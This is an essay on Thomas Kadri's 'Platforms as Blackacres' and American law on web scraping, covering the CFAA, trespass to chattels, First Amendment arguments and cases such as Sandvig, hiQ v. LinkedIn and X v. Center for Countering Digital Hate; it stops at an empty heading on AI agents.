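# Thomas Kadri's "Platforms as Blackacres": websites, trespass law and scraping

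## The article and the computer-trespass law it criticizes

*Platforms as Blackacres* (2022) is an article by the legal scholar Thomas E. Kadri in volume 68 of the *UCLA Law Review*. "Blackacre" is law teachers' traditional name for an imaginary plot of land. Kadri criticizes some American courts for treating every website as a blackacre, private land from which the owner may exclude anyone for any reason. He argues that this violates the First Amendment when a website is open to the general public, and that trespass law should continue to apply only to websites that are closed to the general public.

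For the article, Kadri interviewed a journalist who reports on harmful technologies. The journalist's team gathers information from websites to find trends that platforms would rather hide, and has shown, for example, how Amazon hides cheaper deals from its customers. He would talk only anonymously because his lawyer worried that describing his work would mean confessing to cyber-trespass, Kadri's umbrella term for the crimes and torts of using a computer or website without permission. The story shows a lawyer's caution rather than a prosecution, but caution is a large part of Kadri's subject, since a threatening letter can end a project before any judge sees it.

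Kadri taught at the University of Georgia when he wrote the article and is now a professor of law at the University of Miami, according to the University of Georgia's profile *Thomas E. Kadri*. He earned a doctorate in law at Yale in 2020. Jack Balkin and Robert Post, both First Amendment scholars, supervised his dissertation on free speech and privacy. Kadri's curriculum vitae lists talks on the blackacre argument from October 2019, so he was already making the argument before the Supreme Court narrowed the main federal computer-trespass statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

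The journalist gathers information by scraping, which means using an automated program to collect it from websites. The program, often called a bot, requests a page much as a browser does, picks out the items its operator wants, such as a price or a job title, and copies them into a structured file for analysis. A person could do the same work by hand, but far more slowly. Two bodies of American law, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and an old tort called trespass to chattels, can make scraping unlawful because of the access alone, whatever the scraper later does with the material.

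### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

In a companion essay, *Digital Gatekeepers* (2021), Kadri traces the CFAA to the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager nearly starts a world war after mistaking a Pentagon weapons system for a computer game. President Reagan watched the film in 1983 and asked his generals whether the plot was plausible, and Congress legislated partly in response. At first the law covered only financial records on a narrow set of networks, but Congress removed those limits over time.

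The main provision for scraping is 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)(C). According to the text reproduced in Open Casebook's *CFAA and Web Scraping*, a person violates it by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtaining information from a "protected computer". Most of these elements are easy to prove against anyone who uses the internet. A protected computer is one used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, which includes practically every computer online. According to a 1986 Senate report that Kadri cites, merely looking at information counts as obtaining it. The government doesn't have to show a bad motive or any damage to the computer. In practice, therefore, whether a visit to a website is lawful under this provision depends on authorization.

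A first offense carries a fine, up to one year in prison, or both. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private gain, acted to further another crime or tort, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. A repeat offender faces up to ten years. Anyone who suffers "damage or loss" from a violation may also sue for compensation and an injunction, but only if the violation involved one of five listed kinds of harm. The most obvious for a website owner is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offense, so on the wording alone an owner could count money spent investigating a scraper that did the server no harm.

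In the CFAA, Congress defined "exceeds authorized access" but not "without authorization". The federal appeals court in New York said in 1991 that the phrase was too ordinary to need a definition, when it upheld the conviction of Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program had crashed computers across the early internet. The defense lawyer Jennifer Granick complained that authorization is in the "eye of the beholder". James Grimmelmann, a scholar of internet law, explained why in terms that Kadri adopts. He said the phrase refers to what a computer's owner says about a use, not to what the user does. For example, changing a headline on the *Los Angeles Times* website is maintenance if an editor does it and vandalism if a prankster does. If Grimmelmann is right, the CFAA has no fixed list of forbidden acts, because each website's owner decides what is forbidden there.

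### Trespass to chattels

The tort is much older than the statute and began as a remedy against people who carried off someone else's movable goods (chattels). Courts revived it for computers in the 1990s. In *CompuServe v. Cyber Promotions* (1997), which Open Casebook's *OIL Casebook Topic VIII* reprints, an online service sued a company for e-mailing bulk advertising to its subscribers. CompuServe had told the sender to stop and had installed filters, which the sender evaded by disguising the origin of its messages. Judge Graham, of the federal court in southern Ohio, held that electronic signals were physical enough to count as contact with the machines. Contact alone was not enough, however, under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American common law that he consulted. It makes a trespass to a chattel actionable only if the trespass dispossesses the owner,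 impairs the chattel's condition, quality or value, deprives the owner of its use for a substantial time, or harms some other protected interest.

CompuServe could show that the mailings had harmed it. They took up disk space and processing power, and complaints about junk e-mail had risen from about 200 in a year to some 9,970 in November 1996 alone. Graham granted the injunction. He also rejected a First Amendment defense, reasoning that CompuServe was a private company and that enforcing a neutral trespass law on its behalf did not make it a state actor.

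The evidence of harm was much weaker in *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000), an early scraping case from the federal court in northern California. Bidder's Edge, a firm with 22 employees, ran a site that let shoppers search more than a hundred online auction houses at once. To build its database, it sent bots to eBay about 100,000 times a day. After the two companies failed to agree on a license, eBay blocked 169 network addresses it believed Bidder's Edge was using. Bidder's Edge then routed its requests through other computers to get around the blocks. eBay itself estimated that the bots made up at most 1.53 percent of the requests it received, and it could not point to any disruption of its service or specific added cost.

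Judge Whyte nevertheless barred Bidder's Edge from using bots to copy any part of the auction database. He held that using even a small share of the servers' capacity deprived eBay of that share, and that if the court allowed it, other firms would do the same until the system's performance declined. The second reason depends on a prediction about firms that were not parties to the case. Whyte also rejected the argument that nobody can trespass on a publicly accessible website. He wrote that "eBay's servers are private property" and that eBay gave the public conditional access to them.

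Whyte relied on analogies to land more than he seemed comfortable with. When eBay compared the bots to an army of robots marching into a competitor's store, he called the comparison inappropriate, partly because a store is real property. But shortly afterwards he compared eBay to an auction house with a limited number of seats and a right to keep them for bidders. He concluded that an ongoing trespass on a computer system could be "more akin to the traditional notion of a trespass to real property" than to a trespass to chattels.

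Three years later, the California Supreme Court narrowed the tort in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent six e-mails criticizing the company's employment practices to about 35,000 of its staff, over Intel's objection. According to Internet Library, a digest of internet cases, the messages neither slowed nor disrupted Intel's system, and the court ruled against Intel by four votes to three. The majority held that the tort does not cover an electronic communication that "neither damages the recipient computer system nor impairs its functioning". The court said that e-mail had no special immunity, and that Intel lost because it had not proved an injury to its property or to its legal interest in that property.

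The same requirement has kept the tort from protecting information generally. In 2022 the California Court of Appeal applied *Hamidi* to a claim that insurance companies and investigators had copied two people's electronic litigation files, and held that the plaintiffs had not alleged the necessary injury. Website owners also lost in *Best Carpet Values v. Google*, a dispute over ads that Google's search app displayed with their pages. Eric Goldman's blog post *Web Page Framing Isn't Trespass to Chattels* reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that the owners had no possessory interest in the copies of their pages on users' devices. Goldman criticizes the court for not also holding that electronic files can never be chattels.

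### What changes when a website becomes land

The law protects a possessor of land from intrusion even when the intruder does no damage, but it does not give a possessor of a chattel the same protection. The *Restatement* draws this contrast in a comment that Graham and Whyte both quoted. Two older cases illustrate the difference. In *Glidden v. Szybiak*, the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that pulling a dog's ears was not a trespass to chattels because the dog was unhurt. In *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes*, a company dragged a mobile home across a Wisconsin couple's snowy field after they had refused permission. The damages for the trespass itself were a nominal dollar, but the state's highest court upheld $100,000 in punitive damages.

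Trespass law lets landowners admit one guest and refuse another without a good reason. Kadri calls this power to admit and exclude a "gatekeeper right" and says that courts have often given it to platforms. Under what he names the blackacre principle, a website owner who gives notice that it forbids access may exclude anyone for any reason, backed by criminal and tort law.

Treating a website as land gives a platform much more power to exclude people than *Hamidi* allows. Suppose a journalist's bot reads a few thousand product pages overnight without noticeably affecting the server. Under the chattels tort, the platform has to show that the bot damaged the system or impaired its working, and it will probably fail. If the website is a blackacre, the platform only has to show that it refused permission. The comparison also extends protection beyond the server, which is the chattel. Platforms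 that object to scraping often care about the information on their pages, and a platform that can shut people out of the "place" where the information sits can also control access to the information. The comparison fits private CFAA lawsuits imperfectly because of the $5,000 threshold, but it closely fits criminal liability under § 1030(a)(2)(C).

The comparison also treats a website as a private home rather than a shop. Physical trespass law generally makes it harder for owners to exclude people as they open their property to more visitors. Civil rights law prohibits some reasons for exclusion, and states often require someone to tell a visitor personally to stay out of a mall or store before the visitor becomes a trespasser. Courts have often applied cyber-trespass law without these limits, Kadri observes, so a website with a million daily visitors gets the same protection as a private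 home.

The debate over property metaphors online predates Kadri's article. Adam MacLeod, a law professor at Faulkner University, describes how courts came to treat wrongs on the internet as a kind of trespass by reasoning from familiar legal categories to new facts. Richard Epstein, a leading defender of strong property rights, filed a brief in *Hamidi* urging the court to treat websites and servers like land under trespass law, so that owners would not have to prove harm. The majority declined. Shyamkrishna Balganesh's *Common Law Property Metaphors on the Internet* (2006) objects that judges who stretched trespass to chattels to fit computer networks had in effect made a new property right out of a metaphor. Kadri shares the critics' unease, though his remedy still uses spatial language, since he asks courts to recognize two types of cyberspace.

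### Exclusion by code and exclusion by words

A landowner can forbid entry by telling someone to leave, posting a sign or building a fence. Kadri shows that courts have treated cease-and-desist letters, terms of service and technical barriers, respectively, as the online counterparts. *Platforms as Blackacres* sorts these into computer code and "legal code". A password gate is an authentication barrier, a check that visitors must pass before seeing a page, and it keeps out people without a password even if no law backs it. A prohibition in the terms of service doesn't stop the page from loading, so it has force only if a court will enforce it.

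Courts have disagreed about whether violating a website's written rules can violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In 2003 the federal appeals court in Boston said that a line on a homepage reading "no scrapers may be used" would be fair warning under the CFAA, even on a site with no password. But in 2012 the Ninth Circuit held that breaching a website's terms of service cannot by itself violate the statute, because users would have too little notice of what was criminal.

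*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) shows how easily websites may get around that limit. Power Ventures ran a service that Facebook users could allow into their password-protected accounts. Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its network addresses, but Power Ventures evaded the blocks. As Kadri recounts the case, the trial court treated the evasion as getting around a technical barrier. The Ninth Circuit instead relied on the letter, holding that Facebook had explicitly revoked permission and that Power Ventures acted without authorization from then on, even if users consented. The court distinguished its 2012 ruling on the ground that the letter had supplied the missing notice. Facebook could thus establish liability by putting in a letter a rule that would not have supported liability in its terms of service. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2019), the same court doubted that a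 similar letter was enough when the pages were open to anyone rather than protected by a password.

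## The First Amendment argument and the line between public and private websites

Kadri argues for a First Amendment limit on computer-trespass law, which would bind Congress, the states and judges who apply the common-law tort. If judges only read the CFAA more narrowly, Congress could rewrite it, and all fifty states would still have their own computer-trespass laws. A constitutional limit needs a stronger argument than a narrower reading does, and Kadri's has four steps.

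1. Cyber-trespass law lets courts punish people who ignore a platform's refusal of permission. A federal court in Texas, for example, let Southwest Airlines pursue a CFAA claim against a company that scraped its public website after Southwest had told it to stop.
2. Under the blackacre principle, the platform needs no good reason to refuse. The Ninth Circuit wrote in 2016 that a computer's owner keeps "exclusive discretion" over access.
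3. On a website open to the general public, the information is already in the public sphere.
4. Punishing someone for gathering it therefore undermines the values that the First Amendment protects, so courts should not apply trespass law there.

The claims about refusal describe existing case law, and Kadri documents them at length in *Digital Gatekeepers*. The last step of the argument is the disputed one. A shop can eject a visitor even if its prices are visible from the street, so Kadri needs a reason to treat an open website differently. His reason in *Platforms as Blackacres* is that platforms have unlimited discretion over information that is already public. A platform that can exclude any reader can exclude those who want to study it, and the companion essay points out that academics and journalists struggle to check platforms' claims about their own policies. In 2017, the First Amendment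 scholar Jane Bambauer had similarly questioned a law that imposes serious penalties on people who visit an open website for a purpose its terms forbid.

### The researchers' lawsuit

A federal judge had considered much of this argument before the article appeared. In *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on a suit by four professors and the publisher of *The Intercept*, a news site. Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios planned to send bots to real-estate websites, have each bot browse in ways associated with a particular race, and record which properties it saw. Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson planned to post fictitious employers and job seekers on hiring sites to test whether the ranking algorithms disadvantaged people by race or gender. The titles of the fake jobs would tell real people not to apply. Both plans adapt an older method,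 in which investigators send two people who differ in a single protected trait to apply for the same house or job.

The plans broke the websites' terms of service. Many of the sites banned scraping, and all the hiring sites banned fake profiles. Some websites also required permission for research or banned visitors from disparaging them.

Judge John Bates held that the researchers could sue, even though nobody had prosecuted them and the Justice Department said it did not expect to. In its charging policy, the department said only that prosecution for breaking a website's terms "may not be warranted". Bates found that too weak a promise, partly because prosecutors had once charged a woman under the CFAA for violating Myspace's terms by creating a false profile to bully her daughter's classmate.

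Bates then interpreted the CFAA in a way that made most of the research lawful. He reasoned that scraping a public page is not unauthorized access, because it uses information the visitor is entitled to see. Only Mislove and Wilson's fictitious accounts were still prohibited, because account holders could see information that other visitors could not.

Bates let the First Amendment claim go ahead for those accounts. He applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law serves a significant interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. He doubted that the interest in preventing digital theft and trespass could justify restricting information that a website shows to anyone who creates a username and password.

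The ruling gives Kadri only limited support. Bates was deciding a motion to dismiss, so he only had to ask whether the claim was plausible if the researchers' allegations were true. The claim that survived also concerned false statements made to open an account. Bates protected those under *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court held that a lie does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false. A journalist who scrapes open pages without lying needs an argument that does not rest on *Alvarez*.

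### Property, news gathering and the platforms' own speech

Kadri objects to what courts and prosecutors do after a platform refuses permission. This is the reply to the obvious objection that the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies like Amazon, a point Judge Graham relied on in *CompuServe*. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court applied the First Amendment to a libel suit between private parties because the damages depended on state law. Bates cited that case, and he thought a CFAA prosecution was plainly state action because the government itself would be enforcing the website's terms. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Kadri accepts that platforms should generally be free to slow scrapers down with code, but he would not let them add legal penalties once someone has obtained public information.

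The state can be involved without violating anyone's rights. In *Lloyd v. Tanner* (1972) and *Hudgens v. NLRB* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected the First Amendment claims of people who wanted to hand out leaflets or advertise a strike in private shopping centers. It isn't obvious why a website owner should have less power to exclude people than a mall owner does.

Bates answered that "the Internet is different". He relied on *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that barred registered sex offenders from social media. He also compared the public internet to the National Mall in Washington. A food truck parked there is a private business, but its owner can't have a customer arrested for telling the people in line that the food is bad. The First Amendment doesn't, however, protect a customer who breaks into the locked truck at night to look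 for the recipes. The comparison explains why Bates protects only the open parts of a website. *Packingham* is imperfect support for that protection because a legislature had decided whom to exclude, so the case doesn't settle whether an owner may exclude someone with a court's help.

Epstein (2014) takes the property objection further in *The Irrelevance of the First Amendment to the Modern Regulation of the Internet*, arguing that freedom of speech is coherent only within a system of property rights. For example, your right to speak does not entitle you to enter my house and use my printing press. He sees no constitutional reason to treat a website owner's control over entry differently. In *PruneYard v. Robins* (1980), the Supreme Court let California give leafleters access to a shopping center, but Epstein would not extend that ruling to other kinds of property.

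Kadri's best answer comes from property law, which already gives a mall owner less power to exclude people than it gives a homeowner. Reading a web page also usually leaves it available to everyone else, while taking over a printing press does not. These are good reasons to change trespass law, but they don't show that the Constitution requires this. Epstein could therefore accept some of them and still say that legislatures and common-law judges should make the change.

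Another difficulty is that courts have protected the right to gather information less than the right to publish it. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), the Supreme Court let the government refuse a citizen a passport to visit Cuba, saying that the right to speak and publish doesn't include an "unrestrained right to gather information". In *Houchins v. KQED* (1978), the Court held that journalists had no special right to enter a jail.

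Bates thought these cases were irrelevant because the researchers wanted only for the government not to prosecute them for obtaining what the general public could obtain. They were not seeking access that other people lacked or trying to force a website to hand anything over. He added that six federal appeals courts had recognized a right to record at least some matters of public interest, and he compared scraping to using a tape recorder instead of taking notes.

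This answers *Zemel* well but *Houchins* less completely. The justices in *Houchins* spoke of a right to gather news "by means within the law", and whether scraping is within the law is what is in dispute. The recording cases are therefore more useful to Kadri, although most arose from filming the police, where no private owner was objecting.

Even if gathering public information is a First Amendment right, Kadri's conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. A court applying intermediate scrutiny might strike down the punishment of a researcher but uphold the punishment of someone who scraped the same site to build a database for stalkers. Kadri's rule would prevent a court from weighing those cases differently, because trespass law would not apply to public websites. He would deal with harmful collection and use through other laws. The CFAA also has separate provisions on fraud and damage, and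 the *Sandvig* plaintiffs accepted that those could apply to harmful violations of a website's terms.

Platforms can also claim First Amendment rights of their own. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), decided two years after Kadri's article, the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderate posts. It recognized that a platform can be expressing itself when it curates a feed. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Free Speech and Private Power*, the law professor Eugene Volokh writes that under *Moody*, forcing an owner to give other people a forum raises a First Amendment problem only if the owner is expressing something and the access would "alter or disrupt" that expression. The Court did not recognize a general First Amendment right to control one's property, and it declined to overrule *PruneYard*.

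Volokh is writing about hosting other people's speech, but the same reasoning suggests that *Moody* gives platforms little help against scrapers. A bot that copies a page doesn't change the page or the feed that anyone else sees. Mislove and Wilson's fake profiles are a harder case because they would add material to the site. But *Moody* shows at most that legislatures may sometimes limit an owner's power to exclude, whereas Kadri's argument requires that the Constitution itself limit that power.

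### The statute narrowed, the constitutional question left open

*Sandvig* never settled the First Amendment question. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia resolved the case by interpreting the CFAA again, "without reaching this constitutional question", as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy. Bates held that merely violating a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA. He now read the provision as applying only when someone bypasses an "authentication gate", such as a password restriction.

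This time the fictitious accounts were lawful too. The researchers planned to sign up and pay any subscription fees, and ZwillGen's *Alternative Data* explains that using false names would not make their access unauthorized. Bates reasoned in part that terms of service are often "long, dense, and subject to change", so they give poor notice of what is criminal. Since the research was no longer a crime, he dismissed the case as moot. In ACLU of DC's *Sandvig v. Barr*, the plaintiffs' lawyers warn that the victory was just one judge's opinion.

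### Kerr's gate and Kadri's social test

The idea of an authentication gate comes from Orin Kerr, a scholar of computer crime. In *Norms of Computer Trespass*, Kerr (2016) proposes that access is unauthorized when a computer's owner requires authentication and the person getting in is neither the authenticated user nor that user's agent. In his view, terms of use, hidden web addresses and blocks on particular network addresses are "speed bumps" rather than real barriers, so bypassing them is not trespass.

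In earlier work, Kerr had made an exception for a site that asks for a username and password but accepts any combination, and so lets everybody in. In 2018, Bates refused to read that exception into the CFAA, though he thought a similar distinction mattered under the First Amendment. He reasoned that if merely requiring an account made a website private, *Packingham* would have been decided the other way, because social media sites require accounts for full use.

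Kadri agrees with Kerr's exception as a matter of policy. He gives the example of SSRN, a website where academics post papers, which began asking readers to log in, probably to disrupt automated downloads. Because anyone can create an account, Kadri thinks nobody should face liability for reading his essay there against SSRN's wishes.

The constitutional test in *Platforms as Blackacres* depends on whether a website is public or private. Cyber-trespass law would have no force on public websites and would give "robust privacy protections" on private ones. The distinction depends on "the social structure of communicative practices" on the site, and a password gate alone does not make a site private. Judges would seemingly look at how people actually communicate there, including who can join and whom users expect to be reading. Kadri is more specific about accounts in *Digital Gatekeepers*,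 where he says that a website is public if anyone can get an account by giving basic identifying information or paying a fee.

Kadri thinks payment should not matter to trespass, though contract and copyright law may still limit what a subscriber does with the material. Christine Galbraith's proposed amendment to the CFAA, which he otherwise favors, would protect only information available without a fee.

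Bates wrote in 2018 that the First Amendment gives nobody a right to breach a news site's paywall. That is compatible with Kadri's view if a reader pays and then scrapes, but the two may conflict if the reader gets around the paywall without paying. Taken literally, Kadri's rule would remove trespass liability even then, because anyone could have bought a subscription. The newspaper would have to rely on some other law.

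Platforms might respond to Kadri's rule by closing their websites to the public. Kadri doubts that many would, because they would lose users and the profits from users' data. He thinks that if some did, people would at least have a wider choice of services.

### Four examples

Kadri himself discusses open pages and free sign-up, but any application of his test to a private group or an email account is an inference from its wording.

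Under both tests, a LinkedIn profile that anyone can view is public. If LinkedIn sent a scraper a letter or blocked its network address, Kerr would call either one a speed bump, and Kadri would say that trespass law has no force on a public page anyway.

For a large site with free sign-up, Kerr's general rule points toward liability because there is a password, but his exception removes it if the site accepts everyone. Kadri reaches the same result without an exception. Under his test, a site that asks for an email address is still public, but the answer is less clear once a site screens people. A site that accepts only people with a university address probably isn't public, while one that asks for a university address but rarely checks it could be either public or private. Kerr's exception would raise much the same question.

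Suppose thirty people with the same illness talk in a group on a large social network. Anyone can join the network, but a moderator must approve each new member of the group. An outsider who gets into the group with a stolen password is a trespasser under both tests.

A member who copies the whole discussion is harder to classify. Kerr's rule appears to permit the copying, because the member is an authenticated user. Kadri's test would make the group a private space where trespass law applies, but it doesn't settle whether a member trespasses by copying what the others wrote. If the group had 50,000 members and the moderator approved everyone who asked, it would probably have become public under Kadri's test, even though the approval screen would be the same.

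An email account is private under both tests. Anyone can open a Gmail account, but it gives them access only to their own mailbox, so a court has to look at the particular information rather than the whole service. Bates used the same example, saying that a hacker cannot legally break into a Gmail account and copy the messages.

Kerr's and Kadri's tests may give different results if an account's owner gives the password to an app that sorts mail. Kerr's rule covers an authenticated user's agent, so the app's access seems authorized. Kadri's constitutional rule doesn't obviously help the app, because the mailbox is private and the email provider could refuse permission, as Facebook did with Power Ventures. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Kadri treats this as a separate problem and asks Congress to protect services that connect to a platform with the user's consent.

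Kerr's test is generally easier to predict, since a visitor can usually see a login page. Kadri's requires the visitor to judge how other people use the site, and someone who judges wrongly may have committed a crime. For example, a couple might post wedding photographs at an unlisted web address and send the link only to their guests. Kerr regards a hidden address as a speed bump, so a stranger who found the page could lawfully look at it. Under Kadri's test, the page might well be private because only the guests were sent the link. That result fits the couple's wishes, but the stranger may have no way of knowing them.

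Kerr's approach has some of the same problems, because his exception depends on whether a site really accepts everyone. Annie Lee, whose 2018 article Kadri cites, argues that making liability depend on code also creates uncertainty and vagueness.

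## hiQ v. LinkedIn and the law of scraping since

hiQ Labs sold employers information about their own staff, which it took from LinkedIn profiles that anyone could read without logging in. Its bots copied names, job titles, work histories and skills. One product, Keeper, picked out employees whom other companies were likely to recruit. Another, Skill Mapper, summarized the skills of a whole workforce.

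In May 2017, LinkedIn sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter and began blocking its bots. According to the Northern District of California's *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. Linkedin Corporation*, LinkedIn accused hiQ of violating its User Agreement. LinkedIn also invoked the CFAA, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, California's computer-crime statute and the common law of trespass. hiQ sued, claiming a right to access the public profiles.

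Judge Edward Chen granted hiQ a preliminary injunction that August. He thought LinkedIn was unlikely to win under the CFAA and might be violating California's unfair-competition law, according to Fenwick's *HiQ Labs Scrapes by Again*. He ordered LinkedIn to withdraw the letter and to stop blocking hiQ by technical means. The second order went further than Kadri would, since Kadri would let platforms slow scrapers with code. But Chen rejected hiQ's free-speech claim under the California constitution, which relied on *PruneYard* and was the part of its case closest to Kadri's argument. He doubted that the shopping-center cases could be applied directly to the internet.

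### Two appeals and a settlement

On appeal, hiQ's main claim was that LinkedIn was wrongfully interfering with hiQ's customer contracts. LinkedIn answered that the CFAA overrode this claim because hiQ had no authorization to be on the site. The Ninth Circuit therefore had to interpret the statute, but only provisionally. Because hiQ risked going out of business, it needed only to raise "serious questions" about the merits to keep its injunction. In 2019 the court held that hiQ had raised them.

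LinkedIn also argued that scraping harmed its members' privacy, noting that some 50 million of them had used a setting that stops LinkedIn from announcing changes to their profiles. The judges gave this less weight than the survival of hiQ's business. They warned that letting companies like LinkedIn decide who may collect public data risked creating "information monopolies", in a passage that the lawyer Kieran McCarthy quotes in *After hiQ Labs, Is Scraping Public Data Legal*.

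In June 2021 the Supreme Court vacated that decision and told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider it in light of *Van Buren*. Nathan Van Buren was a police sergeant in Georgia who took money to look up a license plate in a database he could use for work. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the database was open to him even though he had a bad reason for the search.

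The *Van Buren* majority described liability under the CFAA as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", which asks whether a person can or can't enter a computer system or a particular area within it. Someone who enters through an open gate does not violate the statute by having an improper purpose. In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only technology can form a gate or whether "contracts or policies" can too. Much of the dispute about scraping depends on that question. If a written rule can be a gate, a website owner can close it by banning scrapers in the terms of service, and *Van Buren* leaves the blackacre principle almost unchanged.

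The Ninth Circuit ruled for hiQ again in April 2022, in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp*. The judges divided computers into those open to the general public, those that require authorization the visitor has, and those that require authorization the visitor lacks. A public web page belongs to the first group and so has "no gates to lift or lower in the first place". The judges also reasoned that, in ordinary English, turning one person away when everyone may enter by default is "a ban", not "a lack of authorization". For public pages, the ruling largely avoids the question of whether a contract can be a gate, but a platform can still argue that it is one for pages behind a login.

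Kadri discusses the 2019 ruling in *Digital Gatekeepers*, where he calls it a start-up's win over a "Big Tech behemoth". The essay came out in 2021, before the second appeal and the settlement. The abstract of *Platforms as Blackacres* doesn't name any ruling.

hiQ's victories did not save it. In November 2022, Chen held that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's User Agreement, which it had accepted as a LinkedIn user. The breaches were the scraping itself and the use of fake profiles, which hiQ's contractors had created to check data while logged in. Chen left for trial whether LinkedIn had given up its right to object by tolerating the scraping for years. The trial never took place. In December the parties agreed to a judgment for LinkedIn that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). By then hiQ was insolvent.

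For public profiles, Kadri's rule would have removed three of the legal threats in LinkedIn's 2017 letter: the CFAA, the California statute and common-law trespass. The contract claim that hiQ lost would have remained.

### What a constitutional rule would add

For publicly accessible pages, *hiQ* gives scrapers much of the protection Kadri wants the First Amendment to provide, but on weaker authority. The Ninth Circuit held only that hiQ had raised serious questions about whether the CFAA applied, though lawyers often summarize the case as holding that scraping public data is legal. The judges also said that website owners might still sue scrapers for trespass to chattels, copyright infringement, misappropriation or breach of contract, among other claims.

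A First Amendment rule would also bind the states, whose laws can reach further than the CFAA, as California's computer-crime statute does. Congress could not override such a rule by statute, although it could override *hiQ* by amending the CFAA. An amendment is a practical possibility, since Ropes & Gray reports growing interest in Congress and the states in new laws about automated access by AI systems.

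Some litigants have looked for a right to scrape in antitrust law instead, taking up the Ninth Circuit's remark about information monopolies. As McCarthy recounts, hiQ's antitrust claims failed because it had not properly identified a market that LinkedIn monopolized. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn*, the plaintiffs complained that LinkedIn sold data to selected partners while using technical measures to block others. The judge dismissed their claims but allowed them to amend, and was not persuaded that LinkedIn had any duty to share its data.

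### Platforms turn to contract

After *hiQ*, platforms relied more on contract. This matters for Kadri's rule because it limits cyber-trespass law but leaves contract law in place. A platform that loses its trespass claim can often bring much the same complaint as a contract claim.

Extending the First Amendment to those claims would be difficult. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers had promised a political source anonymity and then published his name. The Supreme Court let him sue. It said that enforcing the promise in court was state action, but that the First Amendment did not excuse the newspapers from a general law about keeping promises, since they had chosen to make this one. Kadri might answer that a reporter who promises a source anonymity makes a real choice, while a person who opens a web page with a link to the terms at the bottom may not know there is anything to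 agree to. That answer is good for open pages but much weaker for someone who creates an account and clicks "I agree".

In *Meta v. Bright Data*, Meta sued an unusually well-funded Israeli scraping company over contract terms. Bright Data collected and sold public data from Facebook and Instagram, and Meta had repeatedly demanded that it stop. Bright Data answered that Meta had been its customer for six years, and that Bright Data had closed its Meta accounts before the lawsuit. In January 2024 Judge Chen, who had ruled against hiQ on LinkedIn's contract claim, ruled for Bright Data. He read Meta's terms as governing people's use of their accounts, so they did not prohibit scraping public pages while logged out. He also found that Meta had no adequate evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. Meta soon dropped the case.

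Kadri's rule would not have changed that result, because Bright Data won without it. The rule also would not stop Meta from writing broader terms, though those might not bind a visitor who never accepted them. McCarthy notes that courts have often followed *Register.com v. Verio*, in which a company was liable for breach of contract after it kept using a website whose terms it knew. A cease-and-desist letter can therefore support a platform's contract claim even when it no longer helps under the CFAA.

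X, formerly Twitter, sued the same company and lost in May 2024. Judge William Alsup dismissed the trespass claim because X had not plausibly alleged that the scraping impaired its servers, the same requirement that defeated Intel in *Hamidi*. He dismissed the contract claim over copying and selling posts because it conflicted with copyright law, the subject of the headline of Techdirt's *Musk's ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024). X's users own the copyright in their posts, and X holds only a non-exclusive license. Alsup reasoned that if X could use its terms to forbid copying, it would be running a private copyright system in conflict with the one Congress made.

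Under Kadri's rule, the trespass claim would have failed even if X had shown some strain on its servers, so the rule would matter in a future case with better evidence of strain. The rule would not have affected the contract claim, against which Alsup's copyright reasoning gives scrapers more protection. But Alsup is a district judge, so his decision does not bind other courts, and Congress could change the result by amending the federal statute he interpreted.

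*X v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* involved scraping closer to the journalism Kadri has in mind. The center, a nonprofit, scraped posts for reports that criticized X for leaving hateful content online. It also used another organization's login to obtain data from Brandwatch, a commercial tool for analyzing social media. X sued for breach of contract and violations of the CFAA, and demanded millions of dollars for advertising it had lost after the reports appeared.

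Judge Charles Breyer of the Northern District of California dismissed *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (2024) in March of that year. He concluded that X was trying to punish the center for its speech. X wanted compensation for what advertisers did after reading the center's reports, but it had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to prove that the reports were false. Breyer would not let X recover those damages through a contract claim. The CFAA claim failed because X had not shown the kind of technological harm that the statute counts as a loss.

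Kadri's rule would not have barred either claim. The CFAA claim concerned Brandwatch, which is private under his test because only customers could enter it, and the claim about scraping posts was a contract claim. Free-speech principles helped the center by limiting what X could recover for the publication of the reports, but they did not establish a right to collect the posts. A platform that asked only for the cost of detecting a scraper, or for an order to stop, would be harder to defeat on Breyer's reasoning.

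EFF, a digital-rights group, and the American Civil Liberties Union argued for a broader solution, asking the court to treat the ban on scraping as void because it was contrary to the public interest. Unlike Kadri's rule, this would apply directly to contracts. X appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on September 30, 2026. The judges appeared skeptical of X's case, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned the contract damages, and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information.

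### AI agents and AI training

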